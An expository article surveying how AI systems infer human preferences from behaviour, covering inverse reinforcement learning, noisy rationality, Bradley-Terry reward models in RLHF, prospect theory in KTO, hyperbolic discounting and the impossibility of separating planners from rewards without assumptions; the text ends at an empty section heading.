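# Inferring what people want: assuming a model of human planning or learning one from behaviour

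## Why inferring what people want requires a model of how they plan

In value learning, an AI system works out what people want from evidence such as their actions, instead of relying on its designers to state their goals completely. In one long-studied form, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the system observes someone's behaviour and infers the goals behind it. Researchers turned to IRL because most goals are hard to write down. Chess is an exception. A win counts 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and programs that play against themselves with that scoring rule have surpassed the best human players. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of IRL and its counterpart in economics, contrasts chess with cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, where it is unclear what a programmer should reward.

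An observer can infer a person's goals from their actions only with some idea of how that person's goals lead to actions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects the work to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer sees only the start date, some late nights and a late paper.

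An observer who assumes that the student plans well apart from random slips would infer that the student likes losing sleep over a deadline and missing it. An observer who assumes that the student underestimates how long work takes, a common error called the planning fallacy, would infer that the student wanted to finish earlier. If the observer assumes that the student overestimates instead, the same actions would suggest that the student wanted to finish even later. Another possible assumption is hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give near-term rewards far more weight than distant ones. In that case, the student may have stayed up late because they enjoyed the work, and Shah and colleagues imagine a machine trying to help by deleting the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

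The right answer looks obvious to a reader who knows that the student expected to need two weeks, but a machine given only the student's actions lacks that information.

### Rewards, policies and planners

Researchers usually describe such a situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition rule giving the probability of each next state for each state and action, a reward function, and a horizon (the number of steps the process lasts). The reward function r(s, a) gives a number for how much the person wants to take action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

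*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), for example, models the roads around Pittsburgh with more than 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 900,000 actions, the possible moves at intersections. Each segment has a negative reward, and these rewards stop accumulating when the driver reaches the destination. Along the way, drivers trade off time, safety, stress and fuel.

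Leaving out the reward function gives the world model, w: the states, actions, transitions and horizon. A policy, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It captures everything that watching a person could reveal about how they act in that world. The planner, D, is the procedure that connects the two. It takes a world model and a reward function and returns a policy:

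D(w, r) = π

D contains all of a person's skill and bias. Shah and colleagues show this with simulated agents on a grid where some squares are good, some are bad, and any move may slip sideways. An overconfident agent takes the short path beside the bad squares because it underestimates the risk of slipping, while an underconfident one makes a long detour. A short-sighted agent heads for a small reward nearby without considering the large one further off. These agents can behave differently even with the same map and reward function. Rohin Shah, the lead author, called D a "planning module" on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP and agreed that the phrase belongs in scare quotes. The notation does not require a separate part of the brain for planning.

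The person whose actions the system observes is the demonstrator. An IRL system is given w, observes π or a sample of actions from it, and must infer r. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes an IRL algorithm as inverting a behavioural model, so the algorithm needs such a model to begin with. In the notation above, the observer has one equation and two unknowns, D and r.

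### Where inverse reinforcement learning came from

Other fields worked on this problem before it was called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In 1964 Rudolf Kalman studied an inverse problem of optimal control, which asks what objective a given controller optimises. Starting in the 1970s and 1980s, economists estimated people's preferences from their choices, using models mathematically close to those of IRL. Stuart Russell posed the problem in computer science in 1998. According to an article on the forum LessWrong, one of his motivations was that humans and animals have no directly visible reward function. He also thought that learning a demonstrator's reward could be a useful step towards learning the task.

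Andrew Ng and Russell followed in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which defines the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Assuming that behaviour is optimal fixes D. Even so, Ng and Russell found that many reward functions fit the same policy. For example, any behaviour is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere. As a rule of thumb, they preferred the reward function that makes the observed policy stand out most clearly from its alternatives.

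Real demonstrators seldom act optimally, and sometimes no useful reward function makes all their behaviour optimal. Ziebart and colleagues allowed for this with a model in which drivers are more likely, but not certain, to take better routes. The probability of a route rises exponentially with its total reward, so routes with equal rewards are equally likely. They fitted the model to GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared on average 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route.

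That is evidence that the method predicts well, which it could do without finding out what the drivers wanted. The method matches the features of the demonstrated routes, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. Ziebart and colleagues note that this match guarantees it performs as well as the driver, whatever the driver's true reward weights are.

### Noisy rationality

The standard assumption in IRL is now that people are more likely to choose better actions but don't always choose the best one. Researchers call this noisy rationality or Boltzmann rationality. Stating it exactly requires the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted rewards the person can expect by acting optimally afterwards.

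Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over possible next states s′, T gives their probabilities, the maximum is over the next action a′, and γ is a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. A noisily rational person then chooses action a with probability

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

where the sum now runs over all the available actions. The rationality constant β sets how closely choices follow values. At β = 0 every action is equally likely. As β grows without limit, all the probability moves to the best action, so *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) treats β as a measure of how good an optimiser the person is.

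If two options have values 2 and 1 and β = 1, the exponentials are about 7.39 and 2.72, which sum to 10.11, so the person picks the better option about 73% of the time. With β = 3 that rises to 95%, and with β = 0.1 it falls to 52.5%, which is close to chance.

Now run the example backwards. An observer sees the 73–27 split and wants the values. Dividing one probability by the other and taking the logarithm gives

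ln(P(a) / P(b)) = β (Q(a) − Q(b))

and for this split the left side equals 1. The observer has learned that β times the difference in value is 1, and nothing else. Values of 2 and 1 with β = 1 fit perfectly. So do values of 20 and 10 with β = 0.1, and so do 102 and 101 with β = 1, because only the difference enters. Watching a million more choices would measure the 73% more precisely and leave every one of these explanations standing.

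*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in competitive games, where multiplying the rewards and the randomness of play by the same number does not change the predicted behaviour. A common workaround is to set β to 1 by convention. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the usual model for learning from people's judgements of outputs does this, and that estimating β requires a calibration reward function, meaning a case where the rewards are already known.

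The convention does little harm when one person is making one kind of decision, because the same option is better at any scale. It matters more when a system has to weigh wishes against each other. Someone who picks the better option 73% of the time may have a strong preference and choose carelessly, or have a weak preference and choose very carefully. A system dividing a budget between two such people would need to know which explanation fits each of them.

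The formula also doesn't specify whether noise applies to whole plans or to each step. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes between two points, two of which share their first stretch before splitting. If noise applies to whole routes, each has a probability of one third, but if it applies to each turn, the separate route has a probability of one half and the other two have one quarter each. An observer who assumes the wrong version will mistake an effect of the road layout for a preference.

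Repeated errors cause a deeper problem. Suppose the student from the earlier example writes a paper every term and can start either one month or two months before the deadline. Starting two months ahead is worth 1 unit more to the student, but the student always believes that one month is enough, and starts one month ahead ten terms in a row. With β = 1, the formula gives that run a probability of about 2 in a million. Lowering β raises the probability, but only to about 1 in 1,000 at β = 0, where the student is equally likely to choose either option. A reward function that ranks the one-month start higher can bring the probability close to 1. An algorithm that seeks the best fit will therefore choose that reward function and report that the student prefers to start late.

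Shah made the same point to Filan with a coin that comes up tails every time the person faces a particular situation. A system that assumes noisy rationality has no better explanation for such a run, so it tends to treat the systematic mistake as something the person wanted.

### Why copying people is not enough

Imitation learning skips rewards and fits a policy directly to pairs of situations and actions, so the system does what the demonstrator would probably have done. It needs no planner and no assumption that people choose well. This can be sufficient for tasks where ordinary human performance is good enough and conditions stay the same.

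But imitation can fail when conditions change. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment in which Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant". The ant had been trained to walk by an imitation method, and it now failed completely. With a reward function learned by an IRL method designed for transfer, it could develop a new, crawling gait, because the goal still applied when the old movements no longer worked.

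Not every reward function has that advantage. Rawat and Rust point out that one can always set the reward of each action equal to the logarithm of its observed probability, which fits the behaviour perfectly under the version of noisy rationality they analyse. But this reward is only the policy on a log scale, and its predictions can fail when the environment changes.

A system that imitates a person also does no better than that person. In the earlier example with two options worth 2 and 1, a perfect copy of the person picks the worse option 27% of the time and earns 1.73 on average. A system that assumes noisy rationality infers which option is better, always takes it, and earns 2. It does better only because it treats the person's choices of the worse option as mistakes. If those choices were deliberate, perhaps because the person likes variety, the system is overriding a preference.

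The alignment researcher Paul Christiano's 2015 post *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* centres on this dependence. Christiano set aside the practical obstacles by imagining a system with unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The system must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano called this the easy version of the problem and considered it wide open, even for a person making fairly simple decisions in a toy world.

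In Christiano's argument, the table already predicts everything, so more accurate predictions can't count as progress. A perfectly accurate model of a person leads only to perfect mimicry. To do better than people, a system has to depart from their behaviour somewhere, and something has to determine which parts of the behaviour it keeps and which it throws out. In IRL, the account of human error determines this. "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair," Christiano wrote. Predictive accuracy can't be used to choose the error model either, because two error models can predict the same actions and disagree about which were mistakes, as the explanations of the student's late paper do.

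Christiano was also pessimistic about writing the error model by hand. He argued that human decisions come from a messy collection of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, with no underlying rational agent to which one could add noise. A principled search for what the brain optimises would most likely find "reproductive success", which is not what researchers want to know. He granted that simple error models had been adequate in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but doubted that they would be adequate for designing a city or running a company.

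The argument is based on reasoning rather than experiments, and it allows for some improvement on human performance. When people's errors are random, averaging them out is enough, as with the two options above. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how much human error is systematic. The student's error was systematic, as are many of the errors that psychologists have catalogued.

### Two ways to get a planner

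In a pre-loaded planning model, designers write D themselves before they see any data, perhaps leaving a number such as β to fit. The simplest case is noisy rationality, and more elaborate ones build in particular biases such as hyperbolic discounting. With D in place, only r remains unknown, and the system can solve for it, up to ambiguities like the one over scale. The danger is misspecification, where the system assumes a different planner from the one the person uses. This can lead to mistakes like deleting the student's draft. Shah and colleagues thought it hopeless to know exactly which bias a person is displaying, but granted that anyone who did know all the biases in advance would certainly do better to use that knowledge.

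In their own experiments, Shah and colleagues instead learned the planning model. The system fits both D and the reward function to behaviour, for instance by representing D as a neural network, so nobody has to supply a list of human biases. But if D can be any function, then for every reward function there is some planner that would produce the observed behaviour, as Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018. Shah and colleagues therefore tried to keep their assumptions minimal. They supposed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and also either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows the rewards in some of the tasks.

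So both camps assume something about people that behaviour cannot confirm. Those who specify a planner in advance make a detailed assumption about how people err, while those who learn one make a looser assumption and need enough of the right data to fill in the rest. They disagree about whether the looser assumption is enough to separate a person's aims from their mistakes. They also disagree about whether a specified planner that is somewhat wrong does more damage in practice than a learned one that is somewhat inaccurate.

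## Building in a planning model written in advance

When designers write the planner in advance, the machine can calculate each candidate reward function's likelihood, which is how probable the observed actions would be under that function. By Bayes' rule, the machine multiplies each likelihood by the candidate's prior probability (how plausible it was before any observations) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

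Suppose a person often chooses between tea and coffee, and the machine considers two possibilities, that tea is worth 1 unit more to them than coffee or that coffee is worth 1 unit more than tea. The machine starts with equal probabilities for the two and assumes noisy rationality with β = 1. The person would pick tea 73% of the time under the first possibility and 27% under the second, so after seeing them pick tea once, the machine is 73% confident that they prefer it. After three teas in a row, its confidence is 95%. A machine that also had to learn the planner couldn't become confident so quickly, because three teas would fit equally well with a person who prefers coffee and reliably picks the drink they like less.

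Besides needing little data, a planner written in advance is easy to inspect. It has only a few adjustable numbers, each describing something specific, such as how carelessly a person chooses or how steeply they discount the future. A critic who thinks one of these numbers is wrong can object before anyone uses the system. Designers can also use decades of experiments in psychology and behavioural economics, which have measured some of these numbers in people.

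### The default in current use

Designers most often build in noisy rationality, and they apply it to much more than demonstrations. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of human feedback as a choice from a set of options. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so the robot can compare the two outcomes and infer that the person preferred the one with it off. Designers have to specify the options as well as the planner, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about unseen options can spoil the inference.

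They also give a reason for using the exponential formula. Suppose an observer knows only how far, on average, a person's choices fall short of the best available. Of all the choice rules with that average shortfall, noisy rationality has the greatest entropy (a larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β). It therefore assumes the least beyond what the observer knows, which makes it a sensible default when the observer knows the size of a person's errors but not their direction, though psychologists do know the direction of many systematic biases.

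The same assumption is common in the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and say which is better. Developers use these judgements to train a reward model, which gives each response a score, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. To connect scores to judgements, they usually rely on a rule that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

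P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is noisy rationality with two options and β = 1. During training, the reward model's penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. If the model scores two responses at 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater prefers the first and 1.31 when the rater prefers the second. Over many comparisons, this pushes the scores towards the values that would make the raters' choices most probable if raters chose as the formula describes.

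In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, with a September 2026 edition), Lambert notes that reward modelling and IRL address the same high-level problem, although researchers often treat them as separate subjects. Lambert calls Bradley-Terry models the most common kind of reward model and says that most preference tuning uses them, but *CDRRM* (2026) describes a shift towards generative reward models, which write out reasoning or a critique to explain their judgements.

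A Bradley-Terry model trained on many people's judgements also assumes a way to combine them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling comparisons doesn't recover a neutral human preference, because the score depends on whom the developers sampled and how they fitted the model. Suppose that 73% of raters always prefer response A and 27% always prefer B. The fitted scores will differ by about 1, just as they would if every rater mildly preferred A and chose somewhat carelessly.

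A nearly even split in raters' choices is also ambiguous. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, it means that the two responses are about equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, argues that one response may be much worse in a way raters missed, for instance because it is fluent but subtly misleading. Xing's model multiplies the difference in reward by an attention factor that varies between comparisons, and adds a term for habits such as favouring a familiar format.

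Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. Raters easily see B's advantage over C but barely notice A's advantage over either. A majority gets each comparison right, but a Bradley-Terry model can still rank B above A because B's lopsided win over C has so much influence on the scores.

Xing looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from pairs of language models. The strengths of preference were inconsistent around loops of models, by more than sampling noise would produce, so no single set of scores could reproduce them. Uneven attention would explain the result, but so might differences in taste between voters. Xing's model needs more information than the default one, because comparisons alone can't separate attention from reward. In a second dataset, on perceptual judgements, response times gave information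 that the choices didn't about the size of a difference.

### Building in prospect theory

Other designers have replaced the Bradley-Terry rule with a psychological theory of choice. *KTO* (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization; Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) starts from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to explain how people choose between gambles. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Each extra dollar gained or lost matters less the further the outcome is from that point, and losses matter more than gains of the same size. With the median figures from Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, a gain of x dollars has a value of x^0.88 and a loss of x dollars has a value of −2.25 × x^0.88.

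Winning $100 would then be worth about 58 and losing $100 about −129, so a person would turn down a bet with even odds of either. They would risk $100 at those odds only if they could win about $251 or more. This calculation leaves out how people distort probabilities, a separate part of prospect theory that Ethayarajh and colleagues also leave out.

KTO learns from responses that people have marked as desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need comparisons between responses. Each response's reward is how much more probable the model makes it than when training began, measured on a log scale. KTO then subtracts a reference point, an estimate of the average reward across the model's own responses. An S-shaped curve converts the result into a value, so once a gain or loss is large, making it larger changes the value little. Training is meant to move the rewards of desirable responses above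 the reference point and those of undesirable ones below it.

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that skips the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley-Terry rule. KTO matched or beat DPO in models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. In one test, switching from DPO to KTO raised a model's score on school mathematics problems from 40% to 53.5%. Removing the reference point lowered that score by 4 points, and replacing the S-shaped curve with one that bends the same way throughout lowered it by 11. Researchers have continued to use KTO, for example to make reasoning models more factual in *MR-Align* (2025).

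These results are good evidence that the choice of planning model matters in training, but weaker evidence that prospect theory describes how raters judge text. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced Tversky and Kahneman's curve because it made training unstable, and by default they gave gains and losses equal weight. After adjusting for unequal numbers of good and bad examples, they generally got the best results by giving more weight to gains, the opposite of what people do with money. They concluded that no single loss function is best for every setting. Mathematics scores also measure the trained model's capability, so they don't establish whether the method has inferred what the raters wanted.

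### Hyperbolic discounting

Hyperbolic discounting has a stronger connection to the systematic mistakes that make people's goals hard to infer. In a common version, a reward r that arrives after a delay has a present value of

r / (1 + k × delay)

where k sets how impatient the person is. Suppose k is 0.2 a day. A person offered $100 now or $110 tomorrow compares 100 with 110/1.2, which is about 91.7, and takes the $100. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days, the same person compares 100/7, about 14.3, with 110/7.2, about 15.3, and chooses to wait for the $110.

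If the person can change their mind later, they will. When the $100 is five days away, both options have a value of 50, and after that the $100 looks better. Someone who discounted by a fixed percentage each day would never reverse their choice, because waiting one more day would always reduce the value by the same proportion.

An observer who assumes noisy rationality and a fixed daily discount must treat at least one of the person's choices as a mistake. The hyperbolic formula explains both choices for any k above 0.1. Using it, the observer can also conclude that the person prefers $110 to $100 and took the smaller amount out of impatience, but only because the designer decided to count undiscounted rewards as the person's real preferences.

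The formula doesn't specify whether people foresee their own impatience. A naive planner expects to keep valuing things as they do today, so they plan to wait for the $110 and are surprised when they take the $100. A sophisticated planner predicts the change of mind and may try to prevent it, for example by asking someone else to hold the money until day 31. The two planners can have the same reward function and the same k but behave very differently, so the designer has to model both types.

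### Inferring preferences from a biased planner

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built a system that infers what people want using a planning model written in advance. They were concerned with people like a smoker who wants to quit but smokes every day.

Their simulated people walk around a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. The options include a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice sets off along the shortest route to the café but turns into the second donut store on the way. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids this store. Alice's route makes little sense for someone who simply wants a donut, since the first donut store is closer to her starting point.

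Some invented numbers show how hyperbolic discounting could produce both routes. Suppose a donut is worth 10, the café is worth 25, and k is 1 per step. The nearer donut store is two steps away, the second is three steps away, and the café is five. At the start, the café's present value is 25/6, or about 4.2, and the nearer donut's is 10/3, or about 3.3, so Alice heads for the café. When she reaches the door of the second donut store, a donut is worth the full 10, while the café, still two steps away, is worth 25/3, or about 8.3, so she goes in for a donut.

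Beth has the same preferences but is sophisticated, so she knows this would happen. The detour takes six steps, which gives the café a value of 25/7, or about 3.6. That is still better than the nearer donut store, so she takes the detour.

An observer who knows the other numbers and ignores random slips can also work backwards from Alice's route to infer that the café is worth between 20 and 30. If it were worth less than 20, she would have gone straight to the nearer donut store, and if it were worth more than 30, she would have resisted temptation. The observer can therefore learn from a single walk which food she values more and roughly by how much, even though she never reached the café.

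Evans and colleagues wrote this planner as a short recursive program. Its central equation gives the expected utility (their term for reward) of an action a in state s, as seen from a delay of d steps:

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + k × d) + average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

The average runs over the possible next states s′ and next actions a′. When the person acts, d is 0, and they follow noisy rationality, choosing each action with probability proportional to an exponential of its EU. Naive and sophisticated planners differ only in how they predict a′. A naive planner assumes they will choose the next action using today's discounting, with a delay of d + 1, whereas a sophisticated planner knows the delay will be back at 0 when they choose it.

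Evans and colleagues also allowed for false beliefs. Their program can model the person as assigning a probability to each state of the world, such as whether the noodle shop is open, and updating these probabilities as they see more. The observer must then infer five things: the person's beliefs, their utilities, k, the noise constant, and whether they are naive, sophisticated or free of time inconsistency. Evans and colleagues gave every value within set limits the same prior probability, split the continuous quantities into a grid, and calculated the probability of each combination given the observed actions.

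For Alice's route, the system concluded that she was either naive or choosing very randomly. If she was naive, the café had to be worth more than a donut but not too much more, as in the example above. When the noodle shop was closed and Beth might not have known it, her route could also mean that she was heading for noodles and settled for the café after finding the shop shut. The system gave noodles a high utility only where it also supposed that Beth strongly believed the shop was open.

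The clearest difference from the default approach came from three walks by one person, who chose the donut store twice and the café once. A model without time inconsistency inferred that the person preferred donuts and treated the café visit as noise. The full model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, and this rose when Evans and colleagues lowered the prior probability of high noise.

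To check whether these inferences were reasonable, they asked people to interpret the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 participants first saw the person go to the café twice, then rated possible explanations for Alice's or Beth's route. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth, above explanations such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk.

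In the second experiment, participants saw no earlier walks and wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice and 40 for Beth. The researchers sorted these into categories, and the top three explanations for each route were the same for people and the model. Ordinary preferences and false beliefs ranked above time inconsistency in both. For instance, Alice might have liked the second donut store more, or not known that the first was open. The model ranked time inconsistency lower because time inconsistency produces these routes only within a narrow range of utilities.

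In the third experiment, 50 people were asked about the three walks that included two donut visits, and 54% inferred that the person preferred the café, close to the model's 59%. The reported margin of error was 7 points, so the result is consistent with an even split. It still counts against the idea that people simply assume the most frequent choice is the preferred one, because that assumption would have favoured donuts.

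The experiments support the claim that a few well-chosen biases can capture how people interpret each other in a familiar setting. They can't show that those interpretations are correct, because people may share mistaken theories of one another's behaviour. Evans and colleagues acknowledged this limit and called for other standards for judging such systems.

### Biases as changes to one equation

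A simulated person has a known reward function, so researchers can check an inference against the right answer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used simulations for this reason and because they could not assign biases to real people. They began with the Bellman update, a standard method for finding the best plan:

V(s) ← max Σ T(s′ | s, a) [r + γ V(s′)]

V(s) is the value of being in state s, the maximum is over actions, and the other symbols mean the same as in the formula for Q(s, a). A perfect planner repeats this calculation until the values stop changing. Chan and colleagues created each bias by altering one part of the calculation, and used a number to set how strong the bias is.

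| Bias | Part of the update that changes | Effect on the simulated person |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy rationality | The maximum | Favours better actions but doesn't always take the best one |
| Illusion of control | The transition probabilities T | Treats the likeliest outcome as more certain than it is |
| Optimism or pessimism | The transition probabilities T | Exaggerates the chance of good outcomes, or of bad ones |
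| Prospect bias | The reward r | Feels large gains and losses less than proportionally, and can weigh losses more |
| Extremal | The sum of present and future reward | Cares about the best moment instead of the total |
| Myopic discounting | The discount factor γ | Gives later rewards too little weight |
| Myopic value iteration | The number of updates | Ignores everything beyond a fixed number of steps |
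| Hyperbolic discounting | The form of discounting | Discounts steeply at first and less steeply later |

The experiments tested these biases in 20 randomly generated environments, each with 10 states and two actions. Every action in every state could lead to either of two next states, with randomly chosen probabilities. Three states gave rewards, each with four possible values, so there were 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible reward functions. The machine observed a simulated person for 3, 15 or 30 steps and used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each reward function. Because the calculation was exact, any errors came from the person's behaviour or the assumed planner, not from approximation.

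Chan and colleagues scored the machine by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function. A machine that gives all 64 reward functions equal probability has a log loss of ln 64, about 4.16. The loss is 0 if the machine puts all its probability on the true function, and it grows without limit as the machine puts nearly all of it on a wrong one.

### What biased behaviour can reveal

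When the machine knew the person's planner exactly, it sometimes learned more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. With enough observations, this happened for at least one setting of every bias except prospect bias. The best results after 30 steps came from strong optimism, followed by a version of the illusion of control and then noisy rationality with β = 10. The name "illusion of control" is somewhat misleading here, because at the best setting the person treated the possible outcomes of an action as almost equally likely, which is closer to underestimating their control.

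The result shows that perfectly rational behaviour isn't necessarily the easiest to learn from, but it doesn't mean that bias usually helps. Many settings made inference worse, especially extreme ones, and the main statistical comparison used the best setting for each bias.

A rational person can reveal little about what they want because they take the best action whether it is slightly or vastly better than the alternative. Chan and colleagues proved this with a choice between an action worth 0 and another worth some positive whole number. A rational person always takes the second action, so an observer learns nothing about how much it is worth. A noisily rational person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if it is worth 1, 88% if it is worth 2 and 95% if it is worth 3. An observer who sees enough of these choices can therefore work out the value, but only if they already know β.

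Their example of a driver merging into another lane shows how short-sightedness can have a similar effect. The driver wants to move into the right-hand lane, which has two slower cars in it, and keep to a target speed. The observer knows everything about the driver's reward function except how much the driver cares about speed, which has four possible values. At each moment, the driver plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again.

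A driver who looks seven steps ahead merges between the two cars at all four values, so the observer can't tell whether the driver cares a lot or a little about speed. A driver who looks only three or five steps ahead also merges between the cars when speed matters less. When speed matters enough, this driver tries to overtake the front car by going off the road, because they don't look far enough ahead to see the drawbacks. The observer can infer from this bad manoeuvre that the driver cares a lot about speed.

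With four equally likely values, an observer who learns nothing has a log loss of ln 4, about 1.386. Watching the driver who looked seven steps ahead reduced the loss only to 1.383. The loss was 0.824 for the driver who looked five steps ahead and 0.690 for the most short-sighted driver. Chan and colleagues found the same pattern with a second method, which estimates the reward weights directly. The similarity between the estimated and true weights, where 1 is a perfect match in direction, was 0.35 when the driver looked seven steps ahead and 0.999 when the driver looked three steps ahead.

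The driving test made the observer's task easier by telling it exactly how far ahead the driver planned. The second method also started its search from the true reward weights so that it wouldn't get stuck on a poor answer. The advantage of short-sightedness depends on the scene, and a long-sighted driver could reveal more in traffic where the best manoeuvre depends on how much they care about speed.

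A machine that copied a rational person could fail when conditions changed. Chan and colleagues constructed a case in which a rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about their reward, but a machine needs information about that reward to act well once the effects of the actions change. They suggest training people to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot.

### When the built-in planner leaves out the bias

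Chan and colleagues then had the machine assume noisy rationality with β = 10 for every biased person. This harmed its inferences far more than the biases had when the machine modelled them correctly. In some cases, its inferences were worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its prior. Assuming the wrong planner also seriously harmed inference in the driving simulations.

Evidence can make a machine less accurate if it assumes the wrong planner, because it then misinterprets each action. In the random environments, a machine with no observations would give the true reward function a probability of 1 in 64. If misleading actions reduced this to 1 in 1,000, its log loss would rise from 4.16 to 6.91. More observations of the same kind could reduce the probability further.

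Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a short-sighted person on a grid, who walks to a nearby reward because they don't plan enough steps ahead to consider a more distant one. Their route is therefore almost no evidence about the distant reward. But a machine that assumes noisy rationality treats the person as having weighed both rewards, so it infers that the nearby one can't be much smaller than the distant one.

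These results support putting known biases into the planner, but they don't show that designers have to write those biases by hand, since an accurate planner learned from data would bring the same benefit. Chan and colleagues call for more work on learning models of human irrationality.

The main objection to writing a planner in advance is that nobody has a complete list of human biases or knows which ones apply in a given situation. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that people show a mixture of biases, including some that researchers have yet to discover. Even the eight in their study allow 256 combinations if each is either present or absent, and more if their strengths vary. Each added bias also gives the machine another way to explain the same actions, so a longer list increases the data it needs and reduces one advantage of writing the planner in advance.

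Designers can include more than one bias in a model. Evans and colleagues' system compared naive, sophisticated and consistent planners, and also allowed for false beliefs. But it could only use explanations that its designers had included. Participants in the first experiment considered whether Alice wanted a change from the café, where she had already eaten twice. The model could not represent that explanation because the utility it assigned to each restaurant didn't depend on earlier meals.

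Chan and colleagues offer a partial reply. When their machine assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, in many cases it still did much better than a machine that assumed noisy rationality. Even assuming the wrong type of short-sightedness was better than assuming noisy rationality. This held when the machine assumed steep discounting but the simulated person ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps, and when the machine assumed a fixed number of steps but the person discounted steeply. Designers may therefore be able to use a rough estimate from psychology without measuring each person exactly.

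This reply applies to cases where designers know to include a bias but get its details wrong. Each simulated person had one bias, and the machine's planner contained that bias or a similar one. If designers leave out the relevant bias, their machine is like the one that assumed noisy rationality, which sometimes did worse than a machine that had observed nothing.

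## Why behaviour alone cannot separate planning from preferences

A planner written in advance can leave out the bias that matters. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a machine cannot solve this problem by inferring both the planner and the reward function from behaviour without further assumptions, however much behaviour it observes.

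In the easiest case for the machine, it knows the world model and the person's entire policy π, so it has nothing left to learn from watching. For simplicity, the policy picks one definite action in each state, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. With the world model fixed, the machine needs a planner D and a reward function r such that D(r) = π. Any pair that satisfies this equation is compatible with the person's behaviour.

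### Any reward function fits any behaviour

The basic theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function r, there is a planner D for which D(r) = π. To prove this, let D be the planner that returns π for every reward function.

Suppose a person always picks cake over salad. The planner "pick cake, whatever the rewards" predicts this perfectly whether the person loves or hates cake. As long as planners like this one are allowed, no choice the person makes can rule out any reward function.

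In Bayesian terms, the probability of the behaviour under a given reward function is an average over planners:

P(π | r) = Σ P(π | r, D) P(D)

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the left side has no value without P(D), the prior probability of each planner. The earlier example of tea and coffee shows how much the result depends on this prior. After three cups of tea, a machine that assumed noisy rationality was 95% confident that the person preferred tea. If the machine also allows a 10% chance that the person plans in reverse, choosing the drink they like less 73% of the time, its confidence after three teas is 86% and never rises above 90%, however many more teas it sees. If it gives the two planners equal probability, its confidence stays at 50% however many teas it sees.

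### Why watching more need not help

Researchers already knew that behaviour leaves rewards ambiguous. Armstrong and Mindermann use Amin and Singh's 2016 distinction between two sources of this ambiguity. One is the choice of scale and zero point described earlier, which is mostly harmless because it doesn't change the order of the person's preferences.

The other source of ambiguity is a lack of variety in what the observer has seen. Someone who walks to a bakery every morning might want the bread or the walk. If the bakery starts delivering, the observer can see whether the person still goes out. If the person always acts optimally, an observer could resolve ambiguities of this kind by watching them under every possible set of transition rules.

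That remedy depends on the person being optimal. When the planner is also unknown, a new observation can change what the machine infers about the planner without reducing its uncertainty about the reward function. Suppose researchers watch the cake eater in a hundred restaurants and find that the person orders salad whenever cake costs more than $20. A planner that ignores rewards could have that rule built in. The researchers could also treat the hundred restaurants as one large world in which the first event determines where the person eats. The theorem applies to that world just as it did to the single table. Observing varied tasks can help if the machine also assumes something about how planning stays the same across them, but it can't get that assumption from the observations.

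### How badly a machine could do

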